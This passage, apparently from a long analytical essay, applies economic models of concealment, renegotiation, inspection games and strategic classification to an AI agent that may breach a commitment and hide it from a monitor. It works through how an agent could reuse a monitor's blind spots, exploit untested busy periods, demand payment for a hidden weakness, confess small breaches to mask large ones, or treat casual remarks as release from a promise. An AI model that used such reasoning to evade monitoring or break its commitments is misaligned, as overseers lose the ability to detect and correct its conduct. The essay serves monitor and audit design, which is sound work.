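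This generously assumes that B can detect hiding as reliably as an unhidden breach. If B detected hiding only 30% of the time, the second bond would add 21 instead of 32 and bring S to 53. Either way, B must trust whatever detects the hiding, and A has a reason to evade that too.

### Making concealment less productive

Sanchirico prefers to change the process of investigation so that efforts to hide evidence achieve less. Because this adds no penalty for concealment, it creates no new reason to hide the concealment itself. Courts already do this. A witness has to answer from memory without seeing the questions in advance, while the questioner can use notes and software and can drop any topic for which the witness seems well prepared. Hours of rehearsal therefore help a lying witness less than they otherwise would. Shredding documents also achieves less when employees have a reason to keep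 copies, which they might later trade for leniency.

Tabbach and Nussim, in *Controlling Avoidance*, distinguish punishing avoidance after the fact from regulating it beforehand, for instance with a tax. They find that regulation, where feasible, reduces the incentive to avoid detection.

On the cluster, the simplest change of this kind is to raise k. Doubling it to 20 raises S from 32 to just over 50, a much bigger improvement than doubling the bond, and just enough to deter A when keeping the promise costs 50. If keeping it costs 70, A still evades, and now spends 30 on hiding instead of 22. Sanchirico warns that offenders may try harder to hide if hiding merely becomes harder. In the example, A's effort rises until k reaches about 33, then declines, and stops when k reaches 90. S rises throughout, so B gains deterrence even while A wastes more effort.

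Sanchirico's stricter recommendation is to reduce what each unit of effort achieves, however much effort the offender has already made. Suppose half of the monitor's recall came from evidence that A cannot affect, such as B's own records of when its jobs finished. A's effort could then reduce only the other half, so A would put less effort into hiding, and S would rise to about 70.

| | Effort A spends on hiding | Recall after hiding | Effective sanction |
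|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 22 | 10% | 32 |
| Recall without hiding raised to 99% | 23 | 10% | 33 |
| Bond doubled to 200 | 29 | 5% | 39 |
| k doubled to 20 | 30 | 20% | 50 |
| Half of recall beyond A's influence | 15 | 55% | 70 |

The second row matters to anyone who builds monitors. Raising recall from 90% to 99% on breaches that nobody has tried to hide would be an impressive result on a standard test. But it adds only 1 to the effective sanction against an agent that hides, because A can undo the improvement with about one more unit of effort. A test on unhidden breaches measures D, but B also needs to know k.

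### One blind spot, many breaches

These figures assume that A repeats the full effort for each breach. If that effort goes into finding a blind spot in the monitor, A may be able to use the blind spot again. If A makes the effort of 22 once and then breaches ten times, the effort averages 2.2 per breach. Adding the expected sanction of 10 brings the total to about 12 per breach, instead of 32.

If A knows from the start that it will breach ten times, it has reason to search harder for a blind spot it can reuse. Its best choice is to spend 45, which lowers recall to 1% and the total cost per breach to about 5.5. Keeping the promise cost 10 at signing, so A would gain by evading even before its circumstances changed. In this example, five breaches are enough for that. A promise that A keeps or breaks hundreds of times a day, such as one about job scheduling, is therefore much harder to protect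 than a promise about a single large transaction.

This calculation assumes that B does not learn from the breaches it catches. If B investigates the first flag and closes the blind spot, A has to find another. On average, the monitor first flags A on about the tenth breach at 10% recall, and on about the hundredth at 1%. B can catch A sooner by checking a sample of unflagged cases, and it gains more from each discovery if it fixes the monitor as well as collecting the bond.

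### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes that A knows how its effort affects recall, but A's choice actually depends on what it believes about that effect. Suppose k is really 20 but A thinks it is 10. When keeping the promise costs 50, A spends 22 on hiding and expects to come out 18 ahead. Recall falls only to 30%, so the breach costs A 52, more than keeping the promise would have. B still suffers the breach. A strong monitor deters A only if A knows it is strong, and how much A can know depends on its access to the monitor.

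The smooth curve is also a simplification. If a monitor has a blind spot where its recall is zero, S is at most what it costs A to find and use that blind spot. If that cost is 15, S is no more than 15 whether the bond is 100 or 100,000. At the other extreme, if every breach leaves some evidence that A cannot control, raising the bond still raises S. The exponential curve lies between these cases, and the figure of 32 is not an estimate for a real monitor.

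The model also treats a breach as all or nothing, whereas A could shortchange B by any amount. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) studied this kind of choice in price-fixing cartels. In their model, tougher fines lead cartels to spend more on avoiding detection, which can raise the overcharge instead of reducing the number of cartels. They find this effect only when a leniency program reduces the fine for members who report their own cartel.

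Even without such a program, A has a similar incentive to make large breaches on the cluster. Suppose keeping the promise costs A 50, and a breach half as large saves half as much and is half as likely to be flagged if A does nothing to hide it. A half-size breach then saves 25 and has an effective sanction of 25, so A gains nothing. A gains 8 from a three-quarter breach and 18 from a full one. The saving grows in proportion to the breach, while the effective sanction grows more slowly, so if A evades at all, it does best with a full breach. A different monitor could reverse this. If the classifier ignores any shortfall below, say, 10%, A can fall short by slightly less than that every day at no risk.

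False alarms change the result most. Sanchirico notes that when innocent behavior can also lead to punishment, deterrence depends on how much an offense raises the chance of punishment. At a rate of 1%, false alarms lower the highest cost that A will bear from 32 to 31. They hardly matter until B tries to deter A with a larger bond, because that makes each false alarm more expensive. A bond of 1,000 raises S to 55, but an A that keeps its promise loses an average of 10 to false alarms, so the bond deters A only while keeping the promise costs less than 45. A larger bond does no better, even if A can also spend effort on avoiding false alarms, so at this false-alarm rate no bond would hold A to its promise at a cost of 50. Doubling both k and the bond would lead A to keep its promise at any cost up to about 62.

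Mungan (2018), in *Avoidance, Errors and the Optimal Standard of Proof*, argues that when offenders can avoid detection, courts should convict on weaker evidence than the usual civil standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. For a monitor, that would mean flagging behavior at a lower score, even though operators usually want fewer false alarms. Whether this helps B depends on how the lower threshold affects hiding. If it raises recall on unhidden breaches to 99% and false alarms to 5% but leaves k at 10, A will bear a cost of only 28 before it evades, down from 31. If it also raises k to 20, A will bear a cost of about 47.

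## Why not renegotiate the commitment instead?

When A evades, it spends about 22 on hiding the breach, and neither party gets anything for that effort. A could instead tell B that the promise has become costly to keep and ask for new terms. If A and B know each other's position and can bargain at no cost, some agreement always leaves both better off than evasion would.

### What A and B could agree

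Adding A's losses to B's gives the total loss for each outcome. The bond and any price for release cancel out, because one party receives what the other pays.

| | Promise costs A 50 | Promise costs A 70 |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | 50 | 70 |
| B releases A | 60 | 60 |
| A evades | 82 | 82 |

When keeping the promise costs A 70, release is the cheapest outcome. If A could not hide a breach, its best alternative to release would be to keep the promise, so it would pay up to 70 to be released. B would lose 60 from the release and would want at least that much in return. They would settle on a payment between 60 and 70, and B would be no worse off than if A had kept the promise.

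If A can evade the monitor, a breach costs it only about 32, so it won't pay more than that for release. B will also accept less. If the talks fail, B loses 60 and collects an average of 10 from the bond, a net loss of 50, so it gains from any price above 10. The price now falls between 10 and 32. If they split the difference, A pays 21 instead of 65.

When the promise costs A 50, keeping it is the cheapest outcome for A and B combined. If A couldn't hide a breach, it would keep the promise without being paid. But if A can evade the monitor, keeping the promise leaves it 18 worse off than evading would, while B is 50 better off. A can therefore demand between 18 and 50 to do what it has already promised. If they split the gain evenly, B pays 34.

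A does not evade in either case, but its ability to do so is worth 44 to it when keeping the promise costs 70 and 34 when keeping it costs 50. B's records would show no breaches, but B would still be worse off because of the monitor's blind spot. If B foresees this when it signs, it will ask for more in return for its machines or pool fewer of them.

The timing of the bargain also matters. Once A has spent the 22, a breach costs it only the 10 it still expects to forfeit. B would accept no less than 10 to release A, so at a cost of 70 they then have nothing to gain by agreeing.

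### Terms that nobody would reopen

Economists have mostly studied renegotiation as a threat to good contracts. In *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992) call a contract renegotiation-proof, roughly, if there is no stage at which both parties would prefer to replace it with another agreement. A's promise fails this test when keeping it costs 70, because both parties would prefer release at a suitable price.

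That failure does no harm in itself. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) explains that renegotiation can hurt the parties but not help them if their contract is complete, meaning that it specifies the best course in every circumstance they can verify. Such a contract could have included any later improvement from the start. A's promise is incomplete because it makes no exception for a cost of 70, and renegotiation adds one.

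Renegotiation does damage when a contract relies on a step that both parties will later want to skip. Dewatripont and Maskin give the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that the pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the pupils have studied, and everyone would be happier without the test. But pupils who expect the teacher to cancel it won't study. B's monitor has the same weakness. Once A has run the jobs, checking the record takes B some effort and can't change what A did, so B is tempted to skip the check if it feels sure that A complied.

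*Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) works out how much this costs an employer who cannot see how hard someone works. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a worker's satisfaction is the square root of their pay, minus 1 if they work hard. Hard work succeeds half the time and idling always fails. The employer pays 16 for success and 4 for failure. Hard work then brings an average satisfaction of (4 + 2)/2 − 1 = 2, and idling also brings 2, so the worker is just willing to work hard.

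Suppose the employer and worker can renegotiate after the work is done but before the result is known. The gamble costs the employer 10 on average, but the worker would be just as satisfied with a sure 9. An employer certain the worker had worked hard would therefore offer the sure 9. But a worker who expects that offer will idle and take the 9.

Fudenberg and Tirole prove that the employer cannot guarantee hard work under these conditions. The worker has to idle some of the time, because only the risk of overpaying an idler stops the employer from offering safer pay. In the figures above, shifting a small unit of the worker's satisfaction from success to failure saves the employer 2 units of pay if the worker worked hard and costs 4 if they idled. The employer therefore keeps the original terms only if the worker idles at least a third of the time.

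Courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that forbids renegotiation. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, quote Justice Cardozo's 1919 ruling: "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." They instead propose a contract that makes renegotiation unprofitable. When the employer offers new terms, the worker can secretly report the offer to the original contract, which runs as a program. The program flips a coin and shows the result only to the worker. One result improves the worker's original terms and the other worsens them.

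The worker then accepts the employer's offer only if the coin has made the original terms worse. Half the time, the worker rejects the offer and the employer has to honor the improved terms. If the program improves or worsens the terms by enough, every offer loses the employer money on average, so the employer makes none and the worker always works hard. Attar and colleagues wrote a version in a programming language for blockchain contracts.

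Both models assume that everyone sees the true result of the work. The worker can choose how hard to try but can't make a failure look like a success. The theorems address whether the parties will stick to their terms, and they don't cover an agent that affects how the monitor reads its conduct.

### Punishments that hurt both sides

Parties without a bond often rely on the threat of ending a valuable relationship. Suppose two agents decide each week whether to give each other's jobs priority. If both give priority, each gains 2. If only one does, it loses 1 and the other gains 3. If neither does, neither gains anything. The simplest deterrent is a threat to withhold priority forever after a breach.

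Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that players who can talk may not carry out such a threat, because doing so hurts the punisher too. After a breach, both would rather go back to gaining 2 a week than get nothing. In the usual equilibrium, no player ever gains by changing only its own strategy. Farrell and Maskin add a condition, calling an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no history leaves both players with better prospects than another history does. The threat to withhold forever fails this test. Bernheim and Ray published the same definition in the same year.

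A milder punishment can withstand renegotiation. An agent that has cheated must give the other priority for one week and get none in return, then both cooperate again. The victim gains 3 that week instead of 2, so it has no reason to forgive. The cheating agent gained 1 by cheating and gives up 3 a week later, which is enough to deter it if it values next week at least a third as much as this one. Under the same condition, it will also accept the punishment.

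Farrell and Maskin show that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation players can sustain. The limit matters less when players are patient. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that in almost any two-player game, sufficiently patient players have an efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found an error in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions.

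A's bond works for the same reason as the one-week punishment, since the money goes to B. Suppose the parties had agreed to destroy the bond instead. After a flag, A would pay up to 100 to have B withdraw the flag, and B would gain from any payment. If they split the 100 evenly, A pays 50, so the expected sanction for an unhidden breach drops from 90 to 45. If keeping the promise cost 50, A would then break it openly, without needing a blind spot.

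The parties could try to prevent renegotiation by agreeing to pay an outsider a large sum if it happens. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that the parties can bribe the outsider to ignore the renegotiation, and will want to whenever the original terms are wasteful. They suggest that a reputation for being incorruptible might therefore be valuable, and that a market could develop for people with one.

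### Delegates and secret side deals

Another way to resist renegotiation is to have someone else bargain for you. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, trace this idea to Schelling and illustrate it with a proposer who can make a responder one of two offers. The low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and the high offer reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who bargains in person will accept $1, so the proposer makes the low offer. But suppose the responder hires a delegate who earns a fee only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. A proposer who can read the delegate's contract will then make the high offer.

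The proposer usually can't read the contract between the responder and the delegate. Koçkesen and Ok report Katz's 1991 result that a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with or without delegation if outsiders cannot see the contracts. Koçkesen and Ok find more room for commitment when the proposer can see that the responder has hired a delegate, even if the contract stays hidden. Paying a delegate to accept a low offer would waste money, so the proposer may infer that the delegate has instructions to refuse it.

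That argument depends on the responder and the delegate leaving their contract alone once the game begins. If a low offer arrives, they can gain a dollar to share by secretly rewriting the contract so that the delegate accepts. A proposer who expects this has less reason to fear that a tough delegate will reject a low offer.

Private information can preserve some of the commitment. Dewatripont and Maskin describe Dewatripont's 1988 model, in which a firm promises its workers high severance pay. The promise makes layoffs expensive, so a potential competitor expects the firm to keep its output high and may stay out of the market. If a competitor enters anyway, the firm and its workers would both gain by canceling the severance pay. But if one side knows something the other doesn't, they may take time to agree, and the prospect of that delay can still keep competitors away.

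Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, study contracts that the parties announce publicly but can renegotiate in secret. They find that the announcements can still influence rivals, depending partly on whether one side's delegate gains more from an action when the other side's delegate takes a similar one. Gerratana and Kockesen (2013), in *Commitment without Reputation*, consider a player who moves second and has signed a renegotiable contract with a third party. If the first mover can see the contract, the second mover gets the best result available from any strategy that would survive renegotiation. If the contract is hidden, the outcome is much harder to predict because a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria.

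An AI agent is a delegate of this kind. B can see that it is dealing with A, but it may not see the instructions A's owner has given. While B is deciding whether to pool its machines, the owner could tell A to honor its promises, then change the instructions the next day. B therefore has to consider both what the instructions are now and whether the owner will want to change them.

### When bargaining fails

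The bargains between A and B required each to know the other's position. In practice, B may not know what the promise costs A. If the cost is still 10, A can claim that it has risen to 50 and ask to be paid for keeping its word. B can protect itself by offering to release A from the promise for just under 32, which A would not pay if its cost were 10. This prevents evasion, but it is wasteful when the cost really is 50, because B gives up something worth 60 to save A 50.

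B may also not know whether A can evade, which is a harder problem. Suppose both know that the cost is 50, but only A knows whether it can exploit a blind spot. Any offer good enough for an A that can evade will also attract an A that can't, because without the offer the second would lose 50 and the first only 32. B therefore can't design an offer that only an A that can evade would accept.

The smallest useful offer is to pay A 18 for keeping its promise. If A would otherwise have evaded, B loses 18 instead of 50, a saving of 32. If A would have kept its promise anyway, B wastes the 18. B therefore gains on average only if it thinks the chance that A can evade is above 36%. At 30%, B does best to leave the terms unchanged. Neither party can then suggest a change that the other would accept, so the contract is renegotiation-proof given what B knows, even though A will still evade if it can.

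A could try to convince B by demonstrating a breach that the monitor misses. But B could then retrain the classifier to catch it, and A would lose its bargaining power. If retraining raised A's expected loss from a breach back to 90, A would keep its promise at a cost of 50 without being paid anything. So A wants the money before it reveals the blind spot, while B wants proof before it pays. A trusted third party could hold B's payment while testing A's claim.

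Bargaining also takes time. When keeping the commitment costs 70, agreeing to release A saves the pair 22 compared with evasion. If negotiating costs them more than 22, A will evade even though each knows everything about the other. Negotiating separately over each of the many jobs A schedules in a day could easily cost more than that.

### Who may release an agent's promise

Even when both sides want a deal, the party talking to A may have no authority to release it from its promise. B might be acting for a company that has never allowed it to do so. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models keep track of who has this authority, which the paper calls standing. The person to whom the agent made the promise has standing, as does anyone whom that person or the operator's policy authorizes. Seniority alone does not give a manager standing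 to cancel a promise made to somebody else.

In each test, an AI assistant in a workplace chat promised a colleague to do something once a condition was met, such as booking a room when an agenda was final. Someone then tried to cancel the request. The researchers varied who tried to cancel and how they worded it, whether the assistant had a written policy on cancellations, and how long it had to remember the promise. They ran six models through 1,440 episodes and reported results on the 1,080 they had not used to tune their prompts.

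The larger models tended to accept a cancellation from anyone. Without a written policy, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs after an ordinary colleague directly canceled it, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89%. When the instruction came from the manager, the figures were 100% and 97%. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, more often made the opposite mistake. After the person who had received the promise canceled the request, the model still went ahead in 69% of runs. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then a few turns later acted as if the promise still stood.

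A one-paragraph policy that only the requester or someone they named could cancel a promise helped the larger models. The rate at which gpt-6.1-sol dropped promises without authority and without checking fell from 28% to 1%, counting hints and automated notices as well as direct cancellations. For Qwen3.8-27B, the rate fell from 64% to 21%, no higher than the 25% of promises it dropped when nobody had canceled them. The policy did little to stop Qwen3.5-9B from carrying out canceled promises.

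That habit improved when the researchers gave the models a ledger in which to record each promise and any change to it. But without the policy, the models recorded releases from people who had no right to grant them in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs, and then acted on those entries. The ledger and the policy worked best together. With both, gpt-6-luna, another OpenAI model, handled 83% of episodes correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

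The tests took place in scripted English-language chats, and mostly used one run per episode. The models also had nothing to gain by dropping a promise, so the results are evidence of confusion about authority but not of evasion. Still, an agent that wants to be released could use the same confusion. A could easily get out of its commitment if it can treat a casual "never mind" from anyone on B's side as a release. The monitor may then detect consent that was never given, as Anthropic's classifier did, and miss the breach.

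### Terms that change with circumstances

The parties can avoid some of these difficulties by agreeing on exceptions when they sign. The promise could lapse whenever keeping it costs A more than the 60 it is worth to B. A would then have no reason to evade the monitor at a cost of 70. It would still have a reason at a cost of 50, where the promise would remain in force because both parties want that when they sign. B also needs a way to tell when the exception applies. If A only has to declare that its cost exceeds 60, it will always do so. A published measure of demand on the cluster would be safer, if A can't influence it and it follows A's costs closely.

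Rubinstein and Wolinsky examine a case in which both parties know the relevant facts but cannot prove them to a court. A seller must spend 1.2 to make an item before learning whether it will be worth 1 or 2 to the buyer, which are equally likely. If the buyer can refuse to pay more than the item is worth, no single price covers the seller's cost on average. A price of 1 or less always leads to a sale but brings in at most 1, while a higher price leads to a sale only half the time and so also averages at most 1. Charging 0.9 when the value is low and 1.7 when it is high would bring in 1.3 on average, enough to cover the cost.

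A contract can produce such prices by having the parties state their values and letting them challenge each other, with the sale cancelled if they misbehave. But this threat won't deter them if they will always revive a cancelled sale. Rubinstein and Wolinsky show that if a contract must never lead to a wasteful outcome, even after a false statement, it can only set a constant price. If renegotiation takes time and the parties can't recover what they lose to the delay, a contract can again make the price rise with the value. Some delay in renegotiation can therefore help the parties, even though it also gives A a reason to evade instead of asking for release.

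### A price for leaving

A simpler arrangement lets A leave at a fixed price, whatever its reason. Under the legal idea of efficient breach, a party should break a contract and pay for the harm when performing it would cost more than it is worth. If the exit price equals B's loss of 60, A only needs to compare its own cost with that price, and B does not need to know A's cost. A would keep the promise at a cost of 50 and leave at a cost of 70, which gives the lower total cost in both cases.

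Letting A pay B to leave the commitment works only if A would rather pay than evade. With an effective sanction of 32, A won't pay 60 to leave, so B must set the price below 32. At a price of 31, A leaves whether keeping the promise would cost it 50 or 70. B receives 31 instead of the 10 it could expect from an evading A, and A saves 1. Nobody wastes effort on hiding, but A now leaves when keeping the promise would cost it 50, even though staying would have a lower total cost for A and B.

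An exit price of 60 works once evasion costs A more than 60. If half of the monitor's recall came from evidence outside A's control, the effective sanction would rise to about 70. A would then keep its promise when doing so costs 50, and pay the 60 to leave when it costs 70. A priced exit does not replace a monitor that is hard to evade, because B cannot charge more for exit than evasion would cost A.

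### A discount for confessing

B could also wait until A has broken the promise and penalize it less if it reports the breach itself. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages of self-reporting. The enforcer doesn't have to find offenders who come forward, and those offenders face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Innes, 2001) adds that offenders who report themselves don't need to spend money on hiding. This can let a government deter the same offenses with less enforcement.

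In Innes's proposal, the penalty for a reported violation is slightly below the effective sanction for an unreported one. On the cluster, A would pay about 31 if it confesses to a breach and forfeit its bond of 100 if the monitor catches one. The payments are then the same as with an exit price of 31. But with an exit price, B learns that A is leaving before A stops running B's jobs, so B can make other plans. Neither arrangement gives A enough reason to keep a promise that costs it 50.

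Sanchirico raises two objections. Innes's model assumes that the enforcer knows how a violator's effort affects its chance of being caught, but some violators can hide more easily than others, and the enforcer can't tell which. Suppose B deals with one agent whose effective sanction is 32 and another that hides twice as easily, so its effective sanction is only about 19. If B sets the penalty for confessing at 31, the second agent will keep evading. If B sets it just under 19, both will confess, but the first will now break a promise whenever keeping it means losing more than 19, rather than more than 32.

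The other objection is that an offender can confess to a small violation to hide a large one, if the confession stops or slows an investigation. Sanchirico offers this as one explanation for a pattern that he and Alexander Pfaff found in the US Environmental Protection Agency's self-reporting program, where the violations that companies disclosed were disproportionately minor. A could likewise report a few late jobs each week, pay the reduced charge, and leave B thinking that A had nothing else to confess. B can guard against this by checking A's other jobs as closely after a confession as before, but then loses part of the saving that made self-reporting attractive.

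## How does the committing agent differ from an outside attacker?

What A can demand from B in these bargains depends on how easily A can evade the monitor. People who study evasion often have outsiders in mind, such as spammers trying to get junk mail past a filter. A is an insider because the monitor reads A's own behavior. That gives A some advantages over a spammer, but A also has fewer chances and more to lose.

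### Insiders and outsiders

| | Outside attacker | Agent A |
|---|---|---|
| Control over what the monitor reads | Supplies part of it | Produces all of the behavior |
| Attempts | Often many, under new names | Few, under one name |
| Knowledge of the monitor | Comes from trying things | Comes from the promise, the work and past flags |
| Loss if caught | Often one blocked attempt | A bond of 100 and closer scrutiny |

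A controls how B's jobs run from start to finish, so it may have many ways to break its promise that save it about the same amount. It also knows before B does that the promise has become costly.

A differs from a spammer in how many attempts it gets. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of a spammer's messages and the spammer loses 1 for each blocked message. On average, the first message to get through is the tenth, by which time the spammer has lost 9. A has a 90% chance of losing 100 on its first unhidden breach, and it can't come back under another name. The model of repeated inspections in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) ends as soon as the inspector catches a violation, since a known violator may face much tighter surveillance afterwards. A's position would be closer to the spammer's if its owner ran many copies of it, each with its own small bond, and the copies shared what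 they learned.

A has two other handicaps. As a neural network, it may have little insight into its own workings, so it can be wrong about why it ran a job late or what it will do under a heavier load. B also logs A's behavior, so if the monitor misses a breach today, B can run a better monitor over the same log next month.

Finally, A may not see the monitor's verdicts. A spammer can test a spam filter by sending a message to their own address and checking whether it arrives. A learns that it was flagged when it forfeits the bond, but if nothing happens, A can't tell whether the monitor missed the breach or B is still reviewing it.

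### Average and worst-case recall

Suppose A could break its promise in 1,000 different ways, and the monitor has an independent 1% chance of missing each one. The chance that it catches all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The monitor therefore almost certainly misses at least one, which makes its worst-case recall (its recall on the breach it handles worst) zero, even though its average recall is 99%.

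Worst-case recall matters most against an outsider who can keep trying without penalty and will find a breach the monitor misses after about 100 tries. For an agent that gets one attempt and can't tell which breaches the monitor misses, the chance of being caught depends on average recall instead. If A picks one of the 1,000 breaches at random, it has a 99% chance of losing its bond, so it does better to keep the promise even when that costs it 70.

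The monitor will miss about 10 of the 1,000 breaches, but A doesn't know the monitor well enough to tell which ones. When keeping the promise costs 50, A gains by breaking it only if the chance of a miss is better than even, so A would have to narrow the 1,000 down to fewer than 20 that still include all 10 misses. At a cost of 70, narrowing them down to 33 is enough, while at the original cost of 10, A would have to narrow them down to 11. As the cost of keeping the promise rises, A can therefore gain by acting on less precise knowledge. The k in the earlier formula for the cost of evasion can be read as the cost of getting this knowledge.

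Real misses are unlikely to be independent. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its own classifier came from the same error about consent. When misses cluster like this, an agent that learns of one has a good idea where to find others. Clustering doesn't change the average miss rate, so it doesn't help an agent that knows of no misses.

### Reaching untested ground without a search

Average recall also depends on which breaches occur. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of breaches when the cluster is quiet but only 45% when it is busy, because its builders had few examples from busy periods. If nine in ten breaches in the test came from quiet periods, its measured recall was 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If demand then surges and nine in ten opportunities for a breach come in busy periods, recall falls to 50%, even though A hasn't looked for a weakness and nobody has changed the monitor.

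The surge that makes the promise burdensome to keep also takes A's behavior outside the tested range. An outside attacker would have to search for that region, whereas A reaches it by doing its ordinary work. At 50% recall, A faces an average penalty of 50 for a breach it doesn't hide, so at a temptation of 70 it would gain an average of 20 by breaking the promise openly.

A gains this way only if it knows that recall has fallen. If it still believes recall is 90%, the surge won't tempt it to breach the commitment openly, but the monitor will miss more of A's honest mistakes.

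### Classifiers that people try to game

Computer scientists call the general problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who can spend resources to change the features the classifier uses. In the paper's example, a school knows that children do better if their parents own many books. If the school uses book ownership to decide whom to admit, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

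The Jury can allow for this in advance. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and admission is worth the price of 40 books to every family. If it requires 100 books, any family with more than 60 will buy enough to qualify. If it requires 139, a family with 100 books will buy another 39, but a family with 99 would need 40 and so has nothing to gain. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, although some of their parents have had to buy useless books.

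Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn such classifiers when the cost of a change has a simple form, roughly the value of where the Contestant ends up minus the value of where it started. With arbitrary costs, finding a classifier even close to the best one can be computationally intractable. They tested the method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Once there was even a small amount of gaming, it outperformed a standard classifier, including when their estimate of the spammers' costs was fairly inaccurate.

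Some of this applies to the cluster. Hiding a breach doesn't undo it, just as buying books without reading them doesn't make a better student, and A's effort to hide the breach corresponds to the money spent on books. B could make its monitor stricter to account for that effort, but then even an A that keeps its promise would have to spend effort proving it, like the families with 100 books.

But the Contestant can't choose what it really is, whereas A chooses whether to break its promise. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) is closer to A's situation because its agents can choose between manipulating their features and genuinely improving. When improving is easy, agents start to improve before manipulation becomes worthwhile. When it is hard enough, every agent that responds manipulates. Moving the classifier's threshold changes which agents respond but not which of these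 patterns holds. If keeping a promise is like improving, B can't restore A's earlier pattern of behavior just by changing the score at which the monitor flags a breach.

The Contestant also knows the classifier exactly, so none of its attempts fail. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) criticizes this assumption, citing evidence that real people sometimes put effort into changes that take them in the wrong direction. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), agents can only assign a probability to each classifier the Jury might be using. Computing an agent's best response is then intractable in general. The Jury can sometimes gain by releasing some information about the classifier, if this helps qualified agents pass more than it helps unqualified ones. For instance, B might explain what the monitor counts as equal priority, which would help an honest A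 avoid false alarms, but withhold the test results that show where the monitor fails.

Secrecy alone is a weak defense. Hardt and colleagues warn that details of a classifier can leak, and that outsiders can often work them out from its decisions. A sees fewer decisions than a spammer does, so secrecy should last longer against it. B also has to plan for later versions of the monitor. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies a firm whose first classifier affects the cost of gaming in a second round by an amount the firm can't predict.

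### How often B must inspect

So far the monitor has read everything A does. B might also select some of A's records for a thorough inspection by a person or a slower model. If an inspection finds any breach in the record, the inspection rate replaces recall in the expected sanction. When keeping the promise costs A c and the penalty is F, B then has to inspect at least c/F of the records to deter A. With a penalty of 100, a 30% inspection rate deters A only while keeping the promise costs less than 30. B would have to inspect 50% of the records at a cost of 50, and 70% at a cost of 70.

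Inspections are more effective when combined with the monitor. Suppose B inspects a random 30% of records after the work is done, and A can hide a breach from the monitor but not from an inspection. The inspections cost A an average of 30 per breach. Evading the monitor in the other 70% of cases adds about 28, raising the effective sanction from 32 to 58. That is enough to make A keep its promise when doing so costs 50. If keeping the promise cost 70, B would have to inspect about 44% of the records.

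This works only if A can't predict which records B will pick. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends that audits of AI agents include random samples as well as cases that set off an alarm, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

When B is confident that A complied, it is tempted to skip inspections, just as it is tempted to skip the monitor's check. Consider the case without a monitor, where each inspection lowers B's payoff by 10. If B never inspected, A would do better to break the promise. But if B expected a breach, it would inspect, and A would do better to comply. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium both randomize.

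When keeping the promise costs A 50, B inspects half the time, which leaves A indifferent between keeping and breaking it. A breaks it 10% of the time, because a one-in-ten chance of winning the bond of 100 is worth the 10 that B pays for an inspection. B loses an average of 6 per round. If keeping the promise still cost 10, B would inspect only 10% of the time, but A would break it at the same 10% rate. A higher cost of keeping the promise therefore makes B inspect more often but doesn't change how often A breaks it, which depends on B's inspection cost.

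In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) find the same structure when one language model answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. In equilibrium, the audit rate is the first model's gain from misbehaving divided by its penalty, which is again c/F. A larger penalty reduces auditing, while the rate of misbehavior depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. On the cluster, a larger bond reduces breaches, but only because B collects it. With a bond of 200, an inspection is worthwhile for B once the chance of a breach reaches 5%.

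The equilibrium in Agarwal and colleagues' model is generally unstable during training, so they kept adjusting both models' rewards instead. In coding experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this reduced confident wrong answers by up to 52%.

### Announcing the inspections

B can often do better by announcing its inspection rate and sticking to it. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) considers almost exactly B's situation, in which one player has promised to perform a duty and the other may check from time to time that it has. The inspector can announce a randomized strategy in advance, but the player who made the promise can't threaten to break it. Unlike an extortionist, who can make threats openly, A would have to admit bad faith to threaten B.

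Suppose keeping the promise costs A 50, and B commits to inspecting slightly more than half the time. A then always complies, and inspections cost B about 5, less than the 6 it would otherwise lose. If keeping the promise costs A 70, the inspections would cost B 7, so B would rather not commit to them. But the promise is then worth less to B than it costs A, so A should be released from it anyway.

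The difficulty is that B must keep spending resources on inspections even though it expects them to find nothing. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" that decides with a verifiable probability whether to inspect. On the cluster, a public random number drawn after A finishes its work could make that decision. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the field to the arms control problems of the 1960s and argue that this kind of leadership is a natural fit for inspections. They also treat inspection as a statistical test on data that the inspected party can manipulate, and B's monitor has to rely on such data.

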